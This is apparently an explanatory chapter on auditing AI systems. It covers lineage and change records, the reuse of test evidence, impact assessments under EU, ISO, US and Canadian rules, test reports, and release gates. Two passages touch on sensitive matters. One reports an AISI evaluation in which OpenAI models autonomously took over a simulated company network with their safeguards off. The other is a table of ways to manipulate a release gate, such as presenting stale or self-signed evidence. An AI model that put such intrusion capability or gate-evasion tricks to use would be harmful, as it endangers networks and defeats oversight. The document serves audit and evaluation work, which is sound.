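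The datasheet is better evidence than the filtering log of whether the data suits the purpose. Raji and colleagues give the example of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that developers might use to build a smile detector. The sexes look fairly balanced, with 58.1% of the people labelled female, but 77.8% are 45 or younger. A filtering log would not show the shortage of older faces, because a filter acts only on data already collected. But a datasheet can't show that the duplicate check ran, and its author may have copied the text from the datasheet for an earlier version of the dataset.

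An auditor who suspects that someone invented a lineage record may find traces elsewhere. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the artifacts of AI systems that criminal investigators can use. For purchased data, these include records of the negotiations and the payment, and the access logs on the seller's server. The lender's staff could not easily alter a seller's log, so it would be good evidence of when they downloaded the data. A routine audit would rarely need these records.

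### Development records

Most developers use version control software, which automatically records who changed the code and when. An auditor can compare this history with the reviews to find changes that nobody reviewed or that only the author approved. The auditor can also check how quickly changes were approved. A reviewer who approved 2,000 changed lines within a minute of receiving them probably didn't read them.

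The change log doesn't show which code produced the model, because a developer could train it on a laptop with edits that never reached the shared copy. To identify that code, the auditor needs the record of the training run, with the code version, dataset version, settings and hash of the resulting model. This record is second in importance to the change log, and would matter most if the control were about reproducing the model. The change log matters more here because the lender's control is about review, and a training record can be complete and accurate even if nobody reviewed the code.

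An auditor who has a complete training record may be able to retrain the model. This takes little computing power for a credit model but is usually infeasible for a large language model. Even with a small model, the retrained model file may not match the original exactly unless the developers recorded the random seed, the starting number for the random choices made in training.

### Change requests and reused tests

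A change request describes a proposed change, the reason for it and its risks, and should link to the tests and approval that followed. Auditors who start from the requests will miss any change that nobody requested. The *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, avoid this by having auditors compile a full list of releases from sources such as model registries, training databases and deployment logs, then compare it with the change management system. The sample of releases to inspect should include emergency ones, which are the most likely to have skipped a step. Emergency changes can be approved afterward, but the auditor should check that the emergency was real, that staff did only what the approver allowed, and that temporary changes ended.

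Repeating every test after every change is expensive, so teams reuse old results. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) sets out when this is safe. The old result must be a pass that hasn't expired, signed by someone authorised to do so. The rules for the control being tested, the intended use and every input the control depends on must also be unchanged. The condition on inputs is the difficult one because it relies on someone having listed them all.

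They measured how often such lists are incomplete by replaying 38,083 changes from the histories of 714 public projects that used Data Version Control, a tool that reruns a step only if something on the step's declared list has changed. This rule avoided 83.4% of the work. But in 3.3% of changes, the tool reused a result even though code or settings behind it had changed, and this affected 31% of the projects. They examined 40 of these cases by hand and confirmed a missing dependency in 36. Evaluation steps were the most exposed to this error. At the lender, it could happen if the test script took its definition of "default" from a shared file that was not on the list. A developer could change the definition, and the next test report would still show the old score of 0.78.

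The lender's rate could be very different, because public projects are not a sample of company systems. The automatic analysis also missed some kinds of dependency, so the true rate in these projects is probably higher. Still, much of the problem is easy to fix. Automatically adding all the code that each step imports to its list reduced unsafe reuse to 0.4% of changes, and the tool still avoided 81.6% of the work.

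Digital signatures don't solve this problem. Of nine simulated manipulations, such as presenting evidence from an earlier version, a release check that only verified signatures blocked three, while one that applied all the conditions blocked eight. An undeclared dependency got past every check. Rerunning a sample of the reused tests would catch such dependencies only slowly. If the lender reran a random 10%, an undeclared dependency that affected all four of the year's releases would probably still go unnoticed.

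### Retirement records

When a lender withdraws a model, it should record the decision to retire it, the time it stopped scoring applicants, and whatever the lender archived or deleted. The live log is the best check on the withdrawal, because any score from the old version after that time shows that the withdrawal was incomplete. Under the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines, auditors also compare deletion and archiving logs with the organisation's retention schedule. A deletion log shows that somebody ran a deletion, but copies may survive in backups or at a supplier.

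Deleting training data does not remove what a model learned from it. If a former customer asks the lender to erase their data, the lender needs lineage records it can follow forward from the customer's loan to every model trained on it.

Companies can also delete too much. In a hypothetical audit finding by Gomez and colleagues, a company's routine deletion removed key data about an incident before anyone had investigated it. An applicant whom the lender refused in November may complain in March, after the model has been retired. The lender should therefore keep the retired version and the records behind its decisions for as long as such complaints are possible, while deleting personal data it no longer needs.

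### Evidence from suppliers

Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) is for organisations that buy a model instead of building one. It covers the same controls as the Alliance's companion guidelines for model providers, so comparing the two shows how an auditor's evidence differs between customers and providers.

The provider's auditors check the security of training by reviewing code, data handling and infrastructure. The customer's auditors treat this control as "not directly applicable" and check how well the customer investigated its supplier. They look for documented evidence, such as certificates and outside audits, and don't accept the supplier's own assurances. They also expect the customer's contract to require a log of changes to the model, with the reasons and risks.

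The provider's auditors sample changes to data, code and model weights, while the customer's auditors sample changes to what the customer controls, such as which model version it uses, its prompts, who has access and which content filters are on. The customer can't rely solely on the provider's audits because they would not reveal that the customer's staff had switched off a filter.

The comparison is least convincing for model integrity. The provider should compute hashes for all its model versions and check them at least once a year and whenever a model changes hands. The customer should check the model's integrity before deploying it, but a customer that uses a model over the internet receives only the supplier's version label, not a file it can check. As a partial substitute, it can send the same 200 test applications every week and compare the scores. A sudden shift would show that something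 had changed, though not what. Some of the customer guidelines, including those on adversarial attacks, describe the duties of companies that build applications, so an auditor will have to adapt them.

Suppliers often have legitimate reasons for withholding records, such as trade secrets and data licences. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that suppliers issue signed statements about a model's components, which software could verify without access to the confidential details. A supplier could state that it had a licence for all its training data. The signature would prove who made the statement and that nobody had altered it, but the customer would still have to trust the supplier or an auditor who had seen the licences.

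### Following one release through its records

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* defines traceability as being able to list and verify everything an artifact came from and everything that came from it. Model cards and datasheets each describe a single item, so they can't provide traceability unless the records share identifiers.

For the lender's March version, the impact assessment has a project number, which the data team enters in the lineage record. The training record contains the dataset's identifier, the code version and the hash of the resulting model. The test report, the risk officer's approval and the release entry include that hash, and the scoring software attaches it to every score in the live log. Each score also has an application number, which links it to any human review.

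An auditor can follow this chain in either direction. Auditors can work back from a live score to check whether everything in use had a test, an approval and a planned purpose. For example, they may find the model scoring applications for car loans when the impact assessment covered only personal loans. They can also find a version that went live without approval, which they would miss by working forward from approvals. Auditors can work forward from the impact assessment to check whether the lender did what it had planned, such as monitoring refusals of self-employed applicants.

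Ojewale and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a bank customer who follows the advice of the bank's mortgage chatbot and later learns that the recommended mortgage is unsuitable. Investigators need to know which version of the chatbot was running that day, which prompts and settings it used, who had approved it, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. According to Ojewale and colleagues, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads in many real deployments. They propose a single tamper-evident log that records approvals and waivers alongside technical events, and they provide open-source software for it. The log would save investigators a lot of searching, but it can contain only the events that people or software send to it.

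Some links explain why a control exists. In an example from *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026), a credit model fails a fairness test because one group's approval rate is 0.65 times another's, below the minimum of 0.80. The failed result links to the measure that should have prevented it (reweighting the training data), then to the risk of gender discrimination, the company's objective and its policy, so an auditor can tell which commitment the failure affects. The auditor would still need the hash to check whether the lender had tested the right version.

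A broken link may mean that somebody forgot to enter an identifier, skipped the control, or swapped the model after the test. The gap looks the same in each case, so it doesn't prove that a control failed. How much it matters depends on which record it affects. If the March dataset has no project number, the auditor can probably match it to the right project by asking the data team and checking the dates. If the test report has no version identifier, it shows only that the lender tested some version, and the auditor can't count it as evidence about the one in use.

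Sometimes the auditor can repair the link, for example by finding the tested file in an archive and computing its hash. If the auditor instead reran the test on the live version, a score of 0.77 would be reassuring about the model, but it would not show that the lender had tested that version before releasing it.

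## What can an impact assessment prove?

An impact assessment is a written forecast of how an AI system could affect people, which an organisation should make before committing to the system. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), the final draft of an international standard, defines it as a "formal, documented process" for considering those effects. A company could meet this definition, describe a serious harm accurately, and still go ahead. A completed assessment can therefore show that somebody considered a harm in advance. Together with other records, it may also show that doing so changed the system, but it can't show that the forecast was right.

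### How the lender would do one

The lender's team starts with the intended use, which is scoring applications for personal loans. It should also consider predictable misuse, such as branch staff using the scores to decide which customers to phone about credit cards. Then it lists the people the model could affect. These are mainly applicants, but a refusal can also affect their families.

For each possible harm, the team estimates how severe and how likely it is. One harm is refusing a loan to somebody who would have repaid it. This is more severe for a person who needed to repair the car they drive to work than for a person who wanted a holiday. For likelihood, suppose the lender expects 9,000 of its 60,000 applicants a year to be self-employed, and the team thinks the model will wrongly refuse 4% of them, compared with 2% of employees. The model would then wrongly refuse 360 self-employed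 people a year, 180 more than at the employees' rate.

The team then proposes mitigations. If staff reviewed every refusal of a self-employed applicant and caught two-thirds of the mistakes, 120 wrongful refusals would remain. Somebody with enough authority has to accept that remaining risk, demand more mitigation or stop the project. Refused applicants also need a way to complain. *Assembling Accountability* (2023), a framework for evaluating assessment processes from the research institute Data & Society, includes harms and redress among its ten components.

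The 4% is a guess, because the team makes it before there is a model to test. The lender has only recently begun lending to the self-employed, so its past loans can't supply the figure. Even after using the model for a year, the lender won't know the true number, since it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. An auditor can check the estimate's source and arithmetic, but usually not its accuracy.

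### Four forms compared

The main forms of assessment differ in who must do one, when, and whether anybody has to make a decision at the end.

| | EU: Article 27 of the AI Act | ISO/IEC 42005 | US: memorandum M-25-21 | Canada: Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | Any organisation that chooses to | Federal agencies, for high-impact AI | Federal departments, for automated decision systems |
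| When | Before first use | The organisation decides | Before deployment | At the start of design and again before launch |
| Risk rating | None prescribed | The organisation's own scale | None prescribed | Four levels, based on a score |
| Review or acceptance | None prescribed | The organisation's own approval process | An independent reviewer within the agency, and a signature accepting the risk | Peer review from Level II upwards |
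| Who receives the results | The market surveillance authority | The organisation decides | The person accepting the risk | The public |
| When to update it | When any of its contents is out of date | Before making a change that calls for reassessment | Periodically, and after significant modifications | On a schedule, and when the system's functions or scope change |
| Status | Applies to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 | Published in May 2025 as guidance | Issued in April 2025, with a year for agencies to document compliance | Rules amended in June 2025, tool page updated in May 2026 |

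The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 27* page lists what an EU assessment must contain:

- how the deployer will use the system in its own processes;
- how long and how often it will use the system;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how human oversight will work;
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

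Article 27 covers credit scoring, so the lender will need one of these assessments if its model comes under the high-risk rules. But the lender won't have to rate how severe or likely each harm is, or name anyone who accepts the remaining risk, so an assessment could satisfy Article 27 and still contain no decision for an auditor to test. The Act leaves the template to the AI Office, and the European Commission says it is preparing guidelines that will include one.

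ISO/IEC 42005 is meant for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI (ISO, 2025). It is guidance, so it doesn't prescribe a threshold or a timetable, but an auditor can still hold an organisation to its own written process. For example, if the lender's procedure limits full assessments to "high-risk" systems, then under the draft standard the lender should document what counts as high-risk and what triggers an assessment.

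The American rules come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, replaced an earlier memorandum and requires agencies to compare the expected benefit with their existing process and summarise the costs, neither of which Article 27 mentions. It also produces the clearest evidence of a decision. A reviewer who took no part in development must look for gaps, and the person who accepts the risk must have the reviewer's comments when deciding. An auditor can check whether the comments predate that person's signature.

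Agencies can avoid the assessment in several ways. M-25-21 requires one only for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. Small, short pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. An auditor should therefore start from a list of all the agency's AI systems and look for those without an assessment. Good candidates to examine include a system labeled a pilot that has run nationwide for three years, or a tool described as advisory whose advice staff follow 99% of the time. Agencies must generally publish summaries of their waivers, but M-25-21 doesn't require them to publish the assessments, so outsiders may find the waivers easier to study.

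### Completion, timing and influence

"We did an impact assessment" can mean that somebody completed it, that they completed it in time, or that it made a difference. An auditor needs different records for each claim.

| Claim | Supporting record | How the record can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The lender completed the assessment | An assessment of an identified system, with the names of its authors and the data behind their estimates | The authors copied the text from another assessment |
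| It did so before the decision | Dated drafts from a version history, compared with the date of the decision | Somebody typed an earlier date on the cover |
| The assessment changed something | A design change, or a cancelled or narrowed use, that refers to the assessment | The developers had already planned the change |

A filled-in form is weak evidence that the assessment was completed if its answers would fit any system. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model used in employment insurance include an answer about how the department would keep the system to its stated purpose. The answer begins by calling strict adherence to the government's guidelines crucial, which would be true of any system they cover. It then describes random manual spot checks of certain claims, which is useful because an auditor can ask for the list of checked claims. Auditors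 can also search an organisation's assessments for identical paragraphs, though some repetition is reasonable when systems share the same safeguards.

To test timing, the auditor first has to identify the decision the assessment should have informed. Under Article 27, that decision is the first use of the system, so an assessment finished the day before launch would be in time but too late to influence the design. The lender's own control is stricter because it forbids development without an agreed purpose. If the assessment's cover is dated 26 January and the first training run was on 2 February, the lender appears to have complied. But if the version history shows that the first draft dates from 10 March, the lender did not comply.

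Dates recorded outside the team are harder to falsify. For example, the entry for a visa assessment on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* has a release date of 21 January 2022 and a modification date of 27 January 2025. An auditor could compare the release date with the system's launch, but would need the original file as well, because the 2025 change could be anything from a corrected typo to a new set of answers.

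As a project moves toward launch, the team learns more about how the system will behave but has less freedom to change the design. Canada deals with this by having departments do the assessment twice. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the second assessment checks that the results reflect the system the department actually built, and the department publishes this one as final. An auditor should ask for both assessments, because differences between them may show what changed during development.

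The hardest of these claims to prove is that an assessment influenced the system. Suppose the lender's plan of 12 January includes no special treatment for self-employed applicants. A draft assessment of 20 January recommends reviewing every refusal of a self-employed applicant, and on 9 February a developer adds that rule to the code, with the assessment's project number in the note. This sequence would be strong evidence that the assessment changed the system. If the rule had already been in the 12 January plan, the assessment might only have described it. An assessment that changed nothing isn't necessarily a failure, since a harmless project may need no changes.

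Proof that an organisation consulted people doesn't prove that they influenced its decisions either. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes a pilot in San José, California, that used images to train software to detect potholes and illegal dumping, as well as tents and vehicles that people lived in. The city's privacy office worked with Data & Society on an assessment process that would let community organisations respond to the pilot and inform its scope. Minutes of meetings with these organisations would show that the city listened. To show that the city acted on what it heard, an auditor would need something like two dated lists of the objects the software should detect, with tents only on the earlier one.

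The most persuasive evidence of influence would be a project that an organisation cancelled because of its assessment. Public collections of assessments will mostly lack such cases. In Canada, for instance, departments must publish the final results before a system goes into production, so a project abandoned during design need not appear. An auditor inside the organisation can look for abandoned projects in budgets and meeting minutes.

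### What researchers found in a Canadian assessment

Because Canada publishes its assessments, researchers can study them without the government's help. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) examines the AIA for a system that sorts overseas applications for temporary resident visas. The system divides applications into tiers by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. Officers make all refusals and the final decision on every application. Two of the researchers coded the AIA and a peer review by Canada's National Research Council, noting what each document covered and left out.

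Only nine of the AIA's 65 risk questions called for a long written answer. The assessment contained little about which features of an application the system used, how the tiers worked, or how an applicant's tier affected processing. The department reported that it tested for bias and kept audit trails and logs of overrides, but many of these materials weren't public. An outsider could therefore learn that the department claimed to have these controls, but not whether the controls operated.

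The system's overall rating was Level II, or moderate impact. For its impact on rights and freedoms, the department chose "little to no impact", reasoning that the system only sorts applications, automates only favourable findings and follows the law. Das and colleagues see a mismatch between the two ratings, although both could be correct because the overall rating also reflects matters such as data and project risks. Automating only favourable findings could still harm some applicants. If the system speeds up some applications, others may wait longer, and a delayed visa can make someone miss a wedding or the birth of a grandchild.

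To find out how applicants saw the process, the researchers collected 3,227 posts from five immigration forums on Reddit. Software grouped the posts by topic, and three of the 42 groups, about 5% of the posts, directly concerned these visas. People in them compared waiting times and tried to work out why officers had refused them. These posts show that waiting can be a serious harm, which an assessment should consider, but not that the sorting system caused any of the delays. Forum users also aren't a representative sample of applicants. Comparing waiting times for each tier with those from before the system was introduced would provide much better evidence.

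The peer review gave more technical detail than the AIA. It identified the model as a decision tree, which reaches its result through a series of simple questions, and recommended experimenting with more complex types. The department replied that it had kept decision trees because they were easier to explain. This exchange is good evidence that the department considered the advice. The review focused on the modelling rather than on how officers made decisions, so it offers little support for the department's claims about human oversight.

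This is one assessment, and its faults may not be typical, but it came from a department with an excellent compliance record. *CIMM* (2023), a document from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), reports that the department got a perfect score on the questions about automated decisions in the government's latest management review and has published more AIAs than any other federal body. Evidently, a department can score well on compliance even if outsiders can't learn much from its assessments.

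### Low scores and standard answers

A common criticism of self-assessment is that the people who want to launch a system also decide how risky it is. In Canada, a lower score means less work. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, peer review is required from Level II, so a system scored at Level I does not need it. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a Level III system also needed approval from the head of the department, while a Level II system did not.

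Small differences in the answers can change a system's level. The 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the percentage scored determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. Another 41 questions cover mitigation. If the answers earn at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. This deduction would move a system with 95 risk points from 56% (Level III) to about 48% (Level II). An auditor should therefore test the mitigation answers most carefully when they lowered the level.

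Under the tool's instructions, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer, so a team can get a lower score by knowing less about its system. Choosing the highest-scoring option would be safer because it would give teams a reason to find out. The overall level is also a poor guide to how badly a system could hurt someone. Questions about impact account for only 52 of the 169 points, slightly fewer than questions about data. A system with the maximum for impact and zero for everything else would score 31%, which counts as moderate. No real system would score like that, but the example is a good reason to read the answers as well as the level.

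An incentive to score low doesn't prove that departments do so. The most direct test is reperformance, in which the auditor answers the same questions from the system's records and compares the scores. Some differences would reflect honest differences in interpretation. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, published in the tool's early days, reports the criticism that the impact score leaves room for interpretation. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the 2025 update to the tool added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts, which should make standard answers harder to give.

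Publishing a self-assessment exposes weak answers to outside readers, and the visa study was possible only because the AIA was public. But readers can check only what a department chooses to write. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found a similar problem in Canada's federal AI register, a separate public list of 409 systems. Its entries included plenty about technical capabilities but little about staff discretion, training or how departments handled uncertainty. An auditor can still compare the register with the published AIAs to find systems that may lack one. Many of the listed systems won't need an AIA, because the directive covers only those that make or support administrative decisions about clients.

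Outside consultation helps if the people consulted have different interests from the team's. The immigration department consulted academics, the federal privacy commissioner's office and immigration lawyers about its visa system. Lawyers who represent refused applicants have good reason to point out harms that the department would overlook. A list of the concerns these groups raised, with the department's response to each, is more useful to an auditor than a list of names, which shows only whom the department consulted.

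Reassessment can correct an early score that turned out to be too low, but only if somebody notices that it is due. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new AIA after significant modifications, and M-25-21 counts a modification as significant if it changes the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. Retraining the lender's model on another three months of loans might not qualify, but extending it to car loans would. The lender has four releases a year and should record whether each one requires a new assessment and why. If the entry for the August release is "no change in use or applicants", an auditor can check this against the live log to see whether the model had started scoring car loans.

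## What can a test report prove?

A test report can be excellent evidence that somebody tested a system but weak evidence that the system is safe or fair enough. The lender's report on its March version gives a score of 0.78 against a threshold of 0.75. If the report identifies the version and the auditor finds the same run in the test server's log, the validation team almost certainly ran the test. Whether the model is accurate enough to decide on loans depends on other things, such as whether the past loans resemble today's applications and whether 0.75 is a sensible threshold.

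| Part of the report | Evidence that the test took place | Evidence that the system is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Tester, date and version identifier | Strong, if they match the server log | None, but without the identifier the results don't apply to any known version |
| Result for each test loan | Strong, because thousands of consistent results are hard to invent | Lets the auditor recalculate the score and look for groups with worse results |
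| Description of the test data | Weak | Shows whether the test resembled real use |
| Threshold | Weak | Useful only if someone has explained why a version that reaches it is acceptable |
| Failures and known limits | Fairly strong, since someone inventing a report has little reason to include them | Shows where nobody should rely on the system |

Concluding from a test score that a system is safe enough requires an argument. In industries such as nuclear energy and aviation, companies write this argument down as a safety case, which *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a "structured and substantiated argument" for why a system's risk is acceptable. The lender's argument might be that the model ranks past borrowers well, that this year's applicants resemble them, and that staff catch most of the remaining errors. The test report supports only the claim about past borrowers.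 If the lender has just begun lending to the self-employed, this year's applicants don't all resemble past ones, and a higher test score would not change that.

### What the report has to include

An auditor who wants to rely on a test report, or to repeat the test, needs it to include:

- the identifier of the exact version, covering prompts and input definitions as well as the model file;
- the test data, with its source, size and identifier, and whether any of it was also training data;
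- the settings, which for a language model include its instructions, the tools it could use and how much randomness the testers allowed in its answers;
- how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities;
- the threshold for a pass, and when somebody fixed it;
- every failure, fix and retest.

Overlap with the training data matters because a model can do well on loans it was trained on and badly on new ones. The threshold needs a date because a team could easily set it at 0.75 after seeing a score of 0.78.

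The testers' effort matters most when a report concludes that a model can't do something dangerous. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes its effort in unusual detail, including how many times it ran each model and how much text each model could process per run. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If the testers had made only one attempt, they would probably have reported that the model couldn't finish. Even three attempts might not have been enough, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time has about a one in three chance of failing all three (0.7³).

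Retests can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a poor version has a 20% chance of passing each run of a noisy test. If the team runs the test five times and files only the best result, the chance of a passing report rises to 67%. A retest after a genuine fix is different, because the fix creates a new version with a new identifier. A second run on the same identifier needs an explanation, such as a server crash. Even honest retests can make a test less reliable. If developers adjust the model after each failure on the same 5,000 loans, it may end up suiting those loans and not many others.

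### Raw logs and published summaries

The raw log of the lender's accuracy test has a line for each loan, with the model's score, the actual outcome and the time. An auditor can use it to recalculate the 0.78, find loans the team left out, and check whether the model does worse for some kinds of borrower. A published summary, such as a model card, usually gives only the conclusion and a few figures.

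Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a summary by a company that tests models' hacking abilities, is more informative than many test reports. It compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges of four difficulties. The success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any in the top category. But the summary also says GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 shorter challenges "at least once", which is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. A model with a 20% chance on each try would solve a challenge at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time. The log lists every attempt, so it would provide the missing number.

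There are good reasons not to publish raw logs. A log of successful hacking could help criminals, and the lender's log contains personal data. An auditor with access to the log can check the summary against it and should look especially for failed runs that the summary omits. But the log doesn't help if the test was badly designed. For example, a complete record of 5,000 loans to salaried employees contains no evidence about the self-employed.

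### The UK institute's December 2026 cyber test

On 1 December 2026, the institute published its results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network built to be hard to break into. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, although the institute had not planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

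Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of an ability. A model with a true success rate of 78% would achieve this only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this network is probably above 78%. But that rate applies only to the conditions of the test. The institute disclosed many of these conditions, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists more of them than most coverage does.

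| Disclosed condition | How it limits the result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | It shows what the model can do, not what a member of the public could get it to do |
| No people or AI systems responded to the attack, although automated protection was running | It doesn't show whether the model could escape a security team's notice |
| A set-up error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended | It is better evidence about spreading through a network than about getting in from outside |
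| One security feature was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | A fully protected and updated network might have been harder |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Real networks offer more ways in but are also harder to navigate |
| The models had one narrow goal | It doesn't show how much damage they could do |

AISI deliberately switched off the safeguards to assess the models' maximum capability, which it says is common practice. This kind of test helps show how dangerous a model could be, and the results support OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models in its highest category of cyber risk. But the test provides no evidence about whether the safeguards work. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards. To find out whether those work, an auditor would need a test of the public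 version with them switched on.

The result still has some value despite the set-up error, because the models still had no login details. The institute plans to test an outside start and an existing foothold separately in the next version. Disclosing the error makes the report more reliable, since readers can allow for it. The models could also have done better with more computing power, better supporting software or a human guide, which is why the institute calls their results "a floor, not a ceiling".

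*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI published its own safety document for the model on 17 November. The model's abilities probably changed little in those few days, but an auditor would need to compare the two versions' identifiers before applying the result to the public model. The five hours in the headline was the time of the quickest run, which cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

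### A fairness test on the wrong version

The lender also tests each version for fairness before release. The approval rate for women must be at least 0.80 times the rate for men, a threshold the lender set before any testing. Version 3.1 approved 3,500 of 5,000 men in the test data (70%) and 3,080 of 5,000 women (61.6%). The ratio is 0.88, so the version passed.

Months later, an auditor examines the live model, version 3.2. The fairness report in its release file is for version 3.1. Somebody reused it, reasoning that the developers had made only a small change, adding the number of months an applicant has spent in their current job as an input. The auditor computes the hash of the live model file, and it doesn't match the hash in the report.

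The report is still good evidence that the lender tested version 3.1 and that this version met the threshold. But it isn't evidence that anyone tested version 3.2, so the auditor records a deviation unless the lender can show that the old result was still valid. The auditor can't yet conclude that version 3.2 is unfair, but rerunning the test on the same applications answers that question. In the rerun, version 3.2 still approves 3,500 men but only 2,660 women (53.2%), which makes the ratio 0.76. Perhaps more of the women had recently changed jobs or returned from parental leave. The small change took the model below the threshold, which the missing test would have shown.

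The number of applicants in the test also matters. With 5,000 women and 5,000 men, a ratio as low as 0.76 is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the team had tested version 3.1 on only 200 of each, its ratio of 0.88 would have been compatible with a true ratio from about 0.76 to 1.0. The report would have been accurate and covered the right version, but it would have been too weak to show that version 3.1 was fair enough.

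### When an old result can stand for a changed system

Some changes don't require a new test. In their October 2026 study, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla allow an old result to be reused only if it is an unexpired pass with an authorised signature, and the test's rules, the system's use and every listed input are unchanged. The rules include the list of inputs, the authorised signers and how long a result stays valid. The system's use includes its setting and risk level. An input counts as unchanged if its hash is the same as when the test ran.

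The lender's old fairness report fails the condition on inputs, because the model file is an input and its hash has changed. If version 3.2 had changed only the screen on which staff read the scores, the result could still have applied. A company can decide that some differences don't matter, such as spacing in a settings file, but it must put that rule in its policy, where a reviewer can examine it.

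A valid record doesn't guarantee that a new test would give the same result. The declared list of inputs, D, must also contain D*, the smallest set of inputs that can affect the result. In addition, either the test must always give the same result for the same inputs, or the company must apply the same statistical rule to old and new runs. The lender's fairness ratio is easy to reproduce because the model always gives the same application the same score. If the lender had a chatbot whose answers varied, it would need to decide in advance how many answers to sample and how many bad ones to accept.

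#### The release gate

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built these conditions into a release gate, a program that determines whether a version may go live. The gate uses the current policy to determine which tests are compulsory for the relevant level of risk, then blocks the version unless it has a valid record for each. A separate program, the planner, selects which tests to rerun after a change. The gate doesn't use the planner's output, so a planning mistake can waste time or delay a release but can't let through a version that lacks a valid record.

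They compared this gate with two simpler ones. One released a version if it passed every test the planner had scheduled. The other checked that each compulsory test had a signed pass and that the version named the current policy. They then tried nine manipulations and faults that a gate should block.

| Manipulation or fault | Gate that trusts the planner | Gate that checks signatures | Gate that checks all conditions |
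|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness result for an older dataset | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Result from a different deployment | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Failed privacy result edited to a pass | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
| Developers' signature on their own result | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Expired result | Blocked | Released | Blocked |
| Policy changed before release | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
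| High-risk system submitted as low-risk | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Compulsory test never run | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
| Change to an input missing from the list | Released | Released | Released |

All three gates also correctly released two versions with legitimate evidence and blocked one with a genuine test failure. The lender's mistake with version 3.2 resembles the case where the fairness result was for an older dataset, so a gate that only checked signatures would have let it through. In the case that all three gates missed, somebody had changed the fairness test's group definitions, which were not on the list of inputs.

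#### The replay of 714 projects

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla measured how often lists are incomplete by replaying the histories of 714 public projects that used a tool called Data Version Control. They chose the projects from 3,524 candidates because these had enough steps and history to analyse. The tool would have reused an outdated result in 3.3% of changes. Counting changes to the surrounding software, such as new versions of code libraries, raises the figure to 13.2%, though many of those changes probably had no effect on the results.

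Of 3,969 steps, 54% used at least one piece of the project's own code that was not on their list. Most of these gaps did no harm, because the missing file rarely changed on its own. But 4.9% of reused evaluation results, which auditors rely on most, were out of date, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation.

An outdated result can still be correct. The researchers confirmed by hand that an input was missing in 36 cases. In 14 of them, the change plausibly altered the output, for instance because someone had rewritten the instructions for a language model under test. The other 22 changes were harmless. From these figures and the replay, the researchers estimate that about 1.2% of changes led to the reuse of a result that a new run would plausibly have altered.

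One of the projects sets initial values for homes in Cook County, Illinois, which the county assessor publishes along with its code. In January 2024, someone corrected a line in the script that calculates how uniform and fair the valuations are. The old line capped certain estimates at 1 instead of stopping them from falling below 1. The script was not on the list of inputs, so the software would have kept the old statistics. The replay found outdated results in 83 of the 264 changes before August 2024, when the maintainers added the scripts to the lists, and in none of the 141 changes afterwards. The replay doesn't show that the assessor relied on an outdated figure, since staff could have forced a full rerun.

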